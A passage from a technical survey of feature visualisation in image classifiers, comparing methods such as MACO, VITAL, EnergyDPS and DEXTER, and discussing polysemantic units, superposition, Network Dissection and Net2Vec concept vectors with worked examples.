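| Method on FlexiViT | Distance from real images | FID | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
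| MACO with noise only | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO with neither | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method without them | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Within MACO, the less realistic images reached higher class scores. The table also suggests that the fixed magnitudes only partly explain MACO's advantage, because without transformations MACO does slightly better than the 2017 method on distance but slightly worse on FID.

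Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, although MACO's images did help people predict activations in an experiment described later. They add that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a model has learned, including features it should not be using, but MACO cannot produce such images.

### Matching the activations of real images

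*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a picture to reference images for the chosen unit instead of maximising the unit's activation. It looks for a picture that produces a similar spread of activations to the references in each channel of several earlier layers. For a class, the references are random photographs with that label. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

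VITAL compares a channel's activations in the generated picture with those in a reference by sorting both sets and matching them by rank. Suppose the channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the generated picture and 2, 8 and 4 in the reference. The targets for the three positions are then 8, 2 and 4, and the loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.7. With several references, VITAL averages their sorted values first. The loss depends on how often a pattern occurs but not on where it lies, so a picture that repeats one eye fifty times has a high loss unless the references do the same. Penalties on total variation and on large pixel values remove some of the remaining noise.

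For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much that activation contributes to the chosen unit. If animal ears and grass often occur together, an ear detector's references will contain grass, and the weighting is meant to keep the grass out of the picture.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt and ViT with two patch sizes. ResNet50 assigned 99.9 per cent of its VITAL images to the intended class, against 29.4 per cent for MACO. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the correct class for 66.6 per cent of the VITAL images, 12.9 per cent of the MACO images and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. MACO's scores are surprisingly low, since other networks in Fel's tests recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the images made from ResNet50V2. The two papers used different versions of the network and different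 image sizes, so the scores may depend heavily on such settings.

For one of the ViT networks, CLIP recognised the VITAL pictures more often than real photographs (68.2 against 64.8 per cent), although Görgün and colleagues compare the style of some of them to Manet's paintings. We can learn little about the class unit from this, because in the basic version the loss for a class contains neither the class score nor the weights that produce it. Swapping the output weights for "zebra" and "goose" would change neither the loss for "zebra" nor the picture. The picture mainly shows what photographs of zebras have in common in the network's earlier layers. Görgün and colleagues also tried the contribution weights on classes, which would bring the output weights back into the loss.

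In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL higher than MACO, and their free descriptions of VITAL's class pictures were closer to the class names. In one task, participants judged how well the picture for an inner unit matched the image crops that most activated that unit. VITAL had an advantage in this task because it optimises for similarity to such crops.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a distribution of images. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation. They look for the distribution $q$ that is closest to $p$ among those whose average activation is at least $m$:

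$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over images drawn from $q$. The constraint is soft because individual images may fall below $m$. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ rises with $m$ and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, subtract $\beta \, \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)]$ from the divergence. The result equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$ minus a constant, and this is smallest when $q = q_\beta$.

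Suppose that 99 per cent of natural images have an activation of 0, that 1 per cent show dogs and have an activation of 5, and that one image in a million is a noise pattern with an activation of 10. Activation maximisation without a prior returns the noise. With $\beta = 1$, $q_\beta$ consists of about 59 per cent dogs, 40 per cent other images and 1 per cent noise. With $\beta = 2$, the share of noise rises to 69 per cent. The explanation therefore depends on $\beta$ as well as on the unit and the prior.

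Zhou and colleagues draw images from $q_\beta$ with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a frozen model trained on ImageNet. At each step it predicts the finished image, calculates the activation for that prediction, and shifts the unfinished image along the gradient. This is an approximation, because exact sampling would need a correction at each noise level that generally cannot be calculated.

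They applied it to DINOv3, a large vision model. Their targets came from a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large learned set. For 100 random features, they adjusted EnergyDPS and MACO to reach similar activations, about 16 on average. This comparison is fairer than most, since a method can't gain realism just by exciting the feature less. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. Four people who did not know which method had made the images rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.9 and MACO 1.9, but the raters disagreed widely about MACO, with averages from 1.0 to 2.8.

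### Searching for a prompt

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for words. Their method starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …" and uses BERT, a language model, to fill in the blanks. Stable Diffusion, an image generator controlled by text, draws the result, and the classifier under study scores it. If $d$ is the diffusion model and $w(v)$ the words that BERT chooses when given an extra input vector $v$, the basic objective for a class is

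$$v^* = \arg\max_v \; \log p_k\left(d(w(v))\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$. For a unit inside the network, the activation replaces the log probability. All three networks stay frozen, and the search changes only the 768 numbers in $v$. Because the gradient reaching $v$ was too weak, Carnemolla and colleagues added a term that rewards BERT for repeating words that have worked well so far.

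The main test used a version of ResNet50 and 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, the network's five main features were all parts of the object, and for the other 15 they were all incidental, such as the background. Carnemolla and colleagues made 100 images per class from DEXTER's prompts, and the network assigned an average of 75.4 per cent of them to the intended class.

DEXTER can only produce images that Stable Diffusion can draw from a few words, and many units may not respond strongly to any such image. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature, it reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

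### Telling the prior from the unit

A realistic image would be more faithful if the added realism came from what the unit detects. Realism scores can't test this, because the prior alone can produce a realistic image. Testing it requires changing either the unit or the prior, keeping the other fixed, and seeing which parts of the image change.

The simplest control is to generate images from the prior without guidance from the unit. Zhou and colleagues did this for one SAE feature, and its average activation over 2,000 unguided images was close to zero. Guided images were further from this set the more strongly they activated the feature, so the feature clearly affected the result. The measurement does not show which parts of an image the feature accounts for.

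Carnemolla and colleagues ran a similar control with a prompt that contained only the class name. For the 15 classes with features of the object itself, the network recognised 86.4 per cent of these images, against 87.9 per cent with DEXTER's prompts. A realistic image of a tiger is therefore poor evidence of what the classifier has learned, since Stable Diffusion can produce one that works almost as well without using the classifier. The search helped more for the classes with incidental features, where the network recognised 43.1 per cent of images from the class name alone and 63.0 per cent with DEXTER's prompts, though results varied greatly between classes.

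Another approach is to keep the unit and change the prior, since whatever stays the same in the images is more likely to reflect the unit. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, and the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that one should read each explanation relative to its prior. However, they scored only image quality and did not check whether, for example, a feature for tennis balls still produced tennis balls.

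Another of their experiments comes closer, although they ran it for a different purpose. They guided the sampler with both an SAE feature and $f(x)$, the image's similarity to a text about a great white shark. The resulting distribution is proportional to $p(x)\, e^{\eta f(x)}\, e^{\beta s(x)}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the text. This is equivalent to replacing the prior $p(x)$ with $p(x)\, e^{\eta f(x)}$. In four samples, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the similarity to the text rose from 4 to 41, and the images' content changed greatly. A strong activation therefore leaves much of the image undetermined, and the prior can determine the rest.

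One can also keep the prior and change the network. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER generated images for each classifier, and a language model wrote reports on the images. The reports on the unbalanced classifier mentioned a slight focus on men in the younger class and a predominance of women in the older one, while those on the balanced classifier found no clear gender bias. Since the rest of the procedure was the same, the classifier probably caused the difference.

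But the report on the unbalanced classifier's older class also described youthful features, which is odd for people in their fifties. The classifier, Stable Diffusion or the language model could have introduced them, and one pair of reports isn't enough to tell which.

The most direct test is to change one element of an image and measure the activation again. Carnemolla and colleagues did something similar with words, adding a visual cue from each of DEXTER's reports to the plain prompt and generating new images. The average share of images that the network recognised rose from 64.7 to 81.1 per cent, and 20 of the 30 classes improved. For "rifle", however, the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 points.

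An extra cue can also correct the generator. With one, the class "space bar" rose from 6 to 57 per cent, perhaps because Stable Diffusion did not draw a keyboard from the label alone. Covering the arm in a finished picture of a dumbbell would avoid this problem, because the generator would not be used again. If the activation stayed the same, the arm would have come from the prior.

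## What the images show about single filters and combinations of filters

Most of the well-known examples of interpreting a channel from its image come from *Feature Visualization*, in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert inspected GoogLeNet (often called InceptionV1 in later papers). They identify each channel by its layer and number. The layers run from mixed3a, fairly close to the input, to mixed5b, just before the class scores, so "mixed4a, unit 143" is channel 143 of a layer in the middle of the network.

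### Fur, balls and car bodies

The first image optimised for mixed4a unit 143 contained eyes, and all its curved edges bent downwards, so on its own it might suggest that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images together, with the term that rewards differences, produced some without eyes and one with edges that curved upwards. "Feature Visualization" therefore concludes that the channel responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

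The spoon is the best evidence here, because a detector for dogs' heads should not respond to a spoon. The diverse images are also some evidence, because although the diversity term sometimes adds unrelated eyes, in this case the eyes appeared only without it. The images do not show how much eyes add to the activation, so the channel may still respond more to fur with eyes than to fur alone.

The diverse images for mixed5a unit 9 showed several kinds of ball, which broadened the description, but a single word still covers them. The images for mixed4e unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars, which no obvious word covers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such cases as a sign that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

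Three years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described unit 55 as a channel for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The earlier description had included foxes but not legs, although Olah and Schubert worked on both articles. Both descriptions include animals and cars, but the exact list seems to depend on which images people looked at and how they named them.

Olah and colleagues argue that the channel detects cats and cars separately, rather than a pattern they share, because the optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not something in between. Two eyes do look a little like two headlights, but this would not explain the legs.

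### Polysemantic units and superposition

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, calls a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The paper contrasts such units with a dog-head detector that responds to two related things, heads facing left and heads facing right. Whether two things are related is a human judgement, so the boundary isn't sharp.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already found such mixtures in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), when they made images for units in the fully connected layers near a network's output. One unit's image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and such hybrids often reappeared when the search began from different starting points. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues describe channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly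 to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its MACO image contains parts of both. They point out that an image of a polysemantic channel can also fail by showing only one of the concepts.

Polysemantic units make it hard to trace how a network works. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units. Olah and colleagues based it on a car detector in layer mixed4c, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, they found no equally clean car detector, because the network spread the car signal over several channels that mainly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it did not mix them because it was unable to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing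 saves channels and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training can produce this arrangement. They gave small networks a list of feature values $x$, most of them zero, and trained them to squeeze the list into fewer numbers $h$ and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

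ReLU sets negative values to zero, $b$ is a list of constants, and each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. With five features and only two numbers in $h$, the network kept the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap, which networks without the ReLU never did.

Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features, "cat", "car" and "tree". It can give them the directions (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), which lie 120 degrees apart. A picture of a cat has activations (0.5, 0.87), and the responses along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, so only "cat" remains. A picture of a cat and a car has activations (1, 0) and responses of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. Elhage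 and colleagues call such errors interference. The errors are rare if each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of pictures, because only about 1 per cent of the pictures with any feature have more than one.

The first unit in this example is polysemantic, because a cat alone or a car alone gives it an activation of 0.5, and a picture with both gives it 1. Activation maximisation would therefore tend to produce a hybrid of a cat and a car, even though the network rarely receives one. The same could have happened with the dog and the bathtub.

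The toy networks prove that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The evidence from GoogLeNet is mostly individual cases, such as the car detector and the examples of superposition across layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025). A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), nevertheless names the large number of features as the main reason for polysemantic neurons.

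A mixed image is not enough to show that a layer has run out of units, because a unit can respond to several features for other reasons. A layer with two units has enough room for two features, but if their directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first unit responds to both. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows, in experiments with a similar toy network, that features can also end up on the same unit by chance during training. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that training can settle on polysemantic units even when good performance does not require them.

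Hesse and colleagues separated some mixtures. They estimated how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660 on photographs of clocks and on photographs of cauliflowers. The two lists had a cosine similarity of 0.47, so the two concepts reached the channel largely through different connections. They then made two copies of the channel and removed the cauliflower connections from one and the clock connections from the other.

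Suppose the channel computes $2a + 3b + s$, where $a$ responds to clocks, $b$ to cauliflowers and $s$ to something they share. The copies compute $2a + s$ and $3b + s$. Their sum contains $s$ twice, so a third channel computes $s$ and the network subtracts it. This restores the original activation, so the classifier's output stays the same.

Across all the channels in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic, the copy for a concept averaged 114 or 125 per cent of the original activation on images of that concept, while the other copy gave slightly negative values. The MACO images for clocks and cauliflowers also became more distinct, though the clock image still contained faint cauliflower patterns. The method uses class labels to tell concepts apart, so it could separate clocks from cauliflowers but probably not cat faces from cat legs. *PURE* (2024) describes a related method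 that also separates features by the connections feeding a neuron.

### Maximising a direction

If a feature is spread over several channels, the natural target is its direction. Let $d_z$ be the coordinate of the direction for channel $z$. The quantity to maximise is then

$$\sum_{u,v} \sum_z d_z \, A_{u,v,z}(x)$$

which is a weighted sum of the channel targets. Its gradient is the same weighted sum of the channels' gradients, so the rest of the 2017 method can stay as it is. In the toy layer, maximising the direction for "cat" gives 1 for a picture of a cat but only 0.5 for a picture of a cat and a car. The search no longer gains anything by adding the car.

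The choice of target again changes which image scores highest. Suppose that, for two channels at one position, image A has activations (10, 0) and image B has (6, 8). On channel 1 alone, A scores 10 and B scores 6, but along the direction (0.6, 0.8), A scores 6 and B scores 10.

A third image, C, with activations (20, 0), shows a weakness of this target. C does not activate channel 2 at all, yet its response along the direction is 12, higher than B's 10, only because channel 1 is so strongly active. Cosine similarity, the measure used in the diversity term, corrects for this by dividing the response by the lengths of the two vectors. This gives 12/20 = 0.6 for C and 10/10 = 1 for B, whose activations point exactly along the direction.

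Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, maximised the average cosine similarity over all positions in a layer. They had also tried using a single position, but those images were harder to interpret. Cosine similarity ignores the strength of the activations, so an image with activations (0.06, 0.08) scores 1 for the direction (0.6, 0.8) even though it barely activates either channel.

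Carter, Armstrong and colleagues combined the two measures in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They multiplied the ordinary response by the cosine, raised to a power $n$:

$$\frac{(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d})^{n+1}}{(\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert)^{n}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction. With $n = 0$, the score is the ordinary response, which is 12 for C and 10 for B. With $n = 1$, C falls to 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, B stays at 10, and the weak image scores only 0.1. They also found that rescaling activation space so that it was not stretched in some directions could improve the images, but they did not fully understand why.

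Carter and colleagues also had a way to choose directions. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet, took the activations at one random position in each, grouped similar activations and made an image for each group's average. They did this because the network rarely uses a neuron on its own. Sand and water, for example, had separate images in layer mixed4c but shared a single image in mixed5b. This method ensures that real photographs produce activations like the ones visualised, but an average, like a single unit, can still mix several features.

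Directions may not be the right units either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling up all the activations in a layer can switch units in later layers on or off. The same direction may therefore have a different effect at an activation of 2 than at 20, and a single image made at a high activation could not show this.

### Adding and blending channels

The simplest combination is the sum of two channels. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a channel they called "black and white" to one they called "mosaic", and the optimised image was a black and white mosaic. They compare this with adding and subtracting meanings using word embeddings, which represent words as vectors.

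The result suggests that the search can find one image that activates both channels. But the sum can be just as high when only one channel is active, since activations of (10, 10) and (20, 0) both add up to 20. If one channel is easier to activate, the image may show only that channel's feature. Colour and pattern are also unusually easy to combine, since a mosaic can be black and white. Two channels for different objects might instead produce a hybrid or two objects side by side.

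They also interpolated between pairs of channels. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two channel targets, each image in the series maximises

$$(1 - t)\, a_1(x) + t\, a_2(x)$$

for a value of $t$ between 0 and 1. At $t = 0.25$, for instance, the first channel counts three times as much as the second. To make the series look better, they added a term that kept the activations in lower layers similar from one image to the next, and let the images share part of their Fourier description. This helped objects stay in place while they changed. A smooth series is therefore partly a result of these additions, and one can't conclude from it that the network itself represents a gradual change from one object to the other. They also note that interpolation covers only a few directions, whereas hundreds interact in a real image.

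Researchers still use sums as targets. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) find the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction and make one MACO image that maximises the sum of their activations. They check whether the classifier makes the same prediction for this image. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but only 0.11 for ViT. When they used SAE features instead of neurons, ViT's accuracy rose to 0.99 and ResNet-50's fell to 0.83. The image method was the same, so ViT's poor result seems to come from using neurons as the units to sum. Single neurons may be more useful targets in some kinds of network than in others.

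### Whether random directions are as meaningful as units

If single channels have a special role, images for them should be easier to interpret than images for directions chosen at random. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were among the first to compare the two. They used real images, not optimised ones. For each unit $i$, they looked for the held-out images with the highest values of

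$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a high layer and $e_i$ is the axis for unit $i$. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer, for AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits. With the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. With AlexNet, the top images for a unit also seemed to share a theme, as did those for a random direction. The paper concluded that individual units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the information was in the layer's activation space as a whole.

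The images were judged by eye, and examples were published without a count of how often single filters and combinations had a clear theme. It is also easy to find a theme in a direction's top images. Suppose that all pictures of cars have activations near (10, 0) and all pictures of cats have activations near (6, 8). The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives about 8 for cars and 9.6 for cats, so its top images are all cats and don't show that it responds almost as strongly to cars. A direction close to the first axis has only cars at the top. Almost any direction has one group at the top, and the pictures in that group look alike because the layer gives similar pictures similar activations.

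Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They used a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the positions with the top 0.5 per cent of activations and measured their overlap with each concept's pixels. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4 per cent of the combined area. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

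They then rotated the activation space of a layer with 256 channels in an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the two-channel example, rotating the axes to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) changes image A from (10, 0) to (6, −8), and B from (6, 8) to (10, 0). The next layer could undo the rotation, so the rotated network can classify images exactly as well as before. But the number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If random directions were as interpretable as channels, the number should have stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

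This is much stronger evidence than the 2013 examples, because Bau and colleagues used the same measure before and after the rotation. But they could only count concepts that people had labelled, and a direction might respond to something that has no label. They also compared channels only with random directions, while later work such as Net2Vec compared them with directions chosen to match a concept.

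In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single channels. This fits an 80 per cent fall in the number of concepts, which still leaves one in five. It also fits the 2013 examples from Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that random directions could look meaningful but did not measure how often.

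Elhage and colleagues suggest why channels might be special. If a network applies a function such as ReLU to each channel separately, the channel axes differ from other directions, and training may align features with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings usually have no such function applied to them, so there is no reason to expect their axes to mean anything in particular. A privileged basis makes alignment possible but does not guarantee it, and alignment seems to have failed for unit 55.

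### Checking what the images suggest

The images are most useful as a source of hypotheses to test against other evidence. Olah and colleagues believe that a family of channels in layer mixed3b detects curves, and they give seven kinds of evidence for this. The optimised images contain curves. Photographs that activate a channel strongly contain curves at the expected angle, while those that activate it moderately contain less perfect curves or curves at slightly different angles. Drawings of curves also activate the channels, but straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly. When a photograph is rotated, one channel's activation fades and the activation of the channel for the next angle rises.

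The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. The connections into each channel form a recognisable method for detecting curves, later channels for circles and spirals use the output of these channels, and a set of weights written by hand behaves much like the original. Olah and colleagues still acknowledge that some other, rare pattern could activate the channels. But the optimised images were only part of their evidence, and if the curve hypothesis were wrong, it would probably have failed one of the other tests.

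They describe feature visualisation as establishing a causal link, because the search adds everything in the image to raise the activation. This is roughly right for a simple search but overstated for images made with a diversity term or a strong prior, which can add content of their own. Like the 2017 argument about causes, the description also does not show whether the class scores depend on the channel.

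People's expectations can also affect how they read the images. Dey and colleagues looked for directions along which the images changed in one recognisable way. They first tested this on 28 artificial filters that differed in the width, angle and light-dark order of the stripes they responded to most strongly. One statistical method, independent component analysis, recovered all three properties, while principal component analysis missed the angle. Independent component analysis also recovered every property they had predicted from earlier studies in the first two layers of GoogLeNet. However, they judged by eye whether each property was present, and they warn that people more easily notice a change they already expect. They thought the judgements would be much less certain in later layers, where they had no clear predictions.

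Selected images also can't show how common clear cases are. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert chose the images of random directions in *Feature Visualization* for being interpretable, as the caption states. If they had made images for 500 random directions and had room to print ten, they could have filled the space with clear examples whether 100 of the 500 were interpretable or only ten. Readers can check this for channels, because the appendix contains an image for every channel of GoogLeNet. However, only a few chosen examples also have diverse images and photographs, the kinds of evidence that changed the reading of unit 143. Later experiments with human participants directly compared hand-picked units with random ones.

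## Single filters and concept vectors compared on data

With labelled images, a program can check every filter in a layer against hundreds of named concepts, so the result doesn't depend on how someone interprets a picture. The same images can show whether a weighted combination of filters matches a concept better than any single filter.

### Scoring a filter against labelled regions

Network Dissection, the method behind the rotation experiment, scores each filter as if it were meant to outline objects. For this method, Bau and colleagues merged several existing image datasets into a labelled collection called BRODEN. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories, from colours to whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts towards "black", "leg" and "cat".

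To score filter $k$, the program runs all the images through the network and records the filter's activation $a_k$ at every position. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Next, it enlarges the filter's grid of activations for each image $x$ to the size of the image, interpolating between the grid points. The mask $M_k(x)$ consists of all the pixels where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

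$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote the number of pixels, and both sums run over images with at least one label from the same category as $c$. Suppose dogs cover 1,000 pixels in these images and the mask covers 400, of which 200 lie on dogs. The intersection is 200 pixels, the union is 1,200, and the IoU is about 0.17.

IoU divides by the union, so it penalises both missed pixels and extra ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why this matters with a neuron that is active only on pets. If the score were just the share of the neuron's activations that fall on the concept, it would be as high for "animal" as for "pet", since every pet is an animal, whereas IoU is perfect only for "pet".

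The IoU cut-off of 0.04 for calling a filter a detector is lenient. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, a filter meets it with just under 8 per cent of its mask on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Human raters also checked the labels. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they saw 15 highly activating image patches and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret in conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, partly because BRODEN has few words for simple patterns. The method can only assign concepts from its collection, so it gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had labelled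 "horizontal lines".

A network with few detectors may still represent the concepts. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets training rotate the axes of activation space easily. If so, the concepts would be spread over several filters, and testing filters one at a time would miss them.

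### A weight for every filter

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested combinations of filters directly. They argue that at least some concepts must involve several filters, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network may need. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and they used BRODEN to learn, for each concept, a weight for every filter.

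In the segmentation task, the combination has to mark the pixels that belong to the concept. Its output at each position is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left( \sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big) \right)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the grid of activations for filter $k$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 where the activation exceeds the filter's threshold and 0 elsewhere. The thresholds are set as in Network Dissection. The mask includes every position where the sigmoid $\sigma$ exceeds one half, that is, where the weighted sum is above zero.

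Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a filter that responds to ears, 1 for one that responds to fur and −1.5 for one that responds to grass. At a position where only the fur and grass filters are active, the weighted sum is −0.5, so the mask excludes it. Where only the ear and grass filters are active, the sum is 0.5, so the mask includes it. Using a single filter is the same as setting its weight to 1 and all the others to 0.

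The list of weights is the concept vector. In this task it is a direction in a simplified activation space where each filter is either on or off, so the vector does not reflect how far an activation is above its threshold.

The second task is classification, where the combination has to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. For this, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each filter's activations over its grid, without a threshold:

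$$f(x; w, b) = \sigma\left( b + \sum_k w_k \bar{A}_k(x) \right)$$

where $\bar{A}_k(x)$ is the average for filter $k$ and $b$ is a learned constant. This is a linear classifier like the ones used to obtain concept activation vectors (CAVs), which appear in the tests of dependence in the next section.

Half of the training images for classification contain the concept and half do not, whereas segmentation uses only images that contain the concept, for both training and scoring. To score well on segmentation, a "dog" vector therefore has to separate dogs from their surroundings, but marking the cat in a photograph without a dog does not lower its score. A high segmentation score is thus weaker evidence than a high classification score that a vector is specific to its concept.

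### How much the combinations improve the match

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and measured performance on another. They used 1,189 concepts for classification but only 682 for segmentation, because the others had no pixel labels. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
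|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A combination can copy any single filter by setting the other weights to zero, so with perfect training and unlimited data it would never do worse. In classification, the "best" single filter was the one with the largest weight in the full combination, with its weight then relearned, so another filter might have done better alone.

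For some colours, combinations of filters did up to four times as well as single filters, even though colours are among the simplest concepts. Fong and Vedaldi also tested other networks, and report improvements of two to four times for those trained with labels and five to six times for those trained on unlabelled images, video or sound. The networks trained without labels therefore seem to spread BRODEN's concepts over more filters.

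The failures mostly reflect the data and the training. Many of the concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, so the weights overfitted. Of the 133 classification failures at conv5, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 training images. In segmentation, very small objects caused problems. An object that covers less than 1 per cent of the image may occupy only one or two positions in a deep layer's coarse grid, which helps to explain why the segmentation figures fall with depth. With more labelled examples, combinations would probably outperform single filters more often.

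Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the filters with the largest absolute weights and learning new weights for them. In classification at conv5, performance for most categories stopped improving by about 50 of the layer's 256 filters, and scenes needed only about 15. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

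For materials and parts, adding filters beyond the peak made segmentation worse. Training could have set the extra weights to zero, so it must have failed to find the best weights. The peaks therefore show how many filters this procedure could use with the available labels, and the network's later layers may use more or fewer.

### Filters that match several concepts

A single filter can also be the best match for many concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15 per cent of the filters in conv1 were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and for at least 30 in classification. In most layers, a substantial share of the filters were not the best match for any concept.

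Some concepts have to share a best filter. The first layer has 64 filters for 682 concepts, so each filter is the best match for about 11 concepts on average. Every concept also has a best filter, even if the match is poor. A better test is whether the concepts that share a filter are related. Filter 66 in conv5 responded to sheep, horses and cows, and its masks covered their bodies, so "torso of a farm animal" describes it reasonably well. It isn't specific to any one of the three animals, but it isn't polysemantic like unit 55, which responds to both cats and cars.

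In the deeper layers, a filter that matches a concept well on its own tends to contribute to the combination for that concept, although it is rarely sufficient by itself. For 82 per cent of the segmentation concepts in conv5, a filter's individual IoU was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination, after negative weights were set to zero. In conv1, this held for only 47 per cent.

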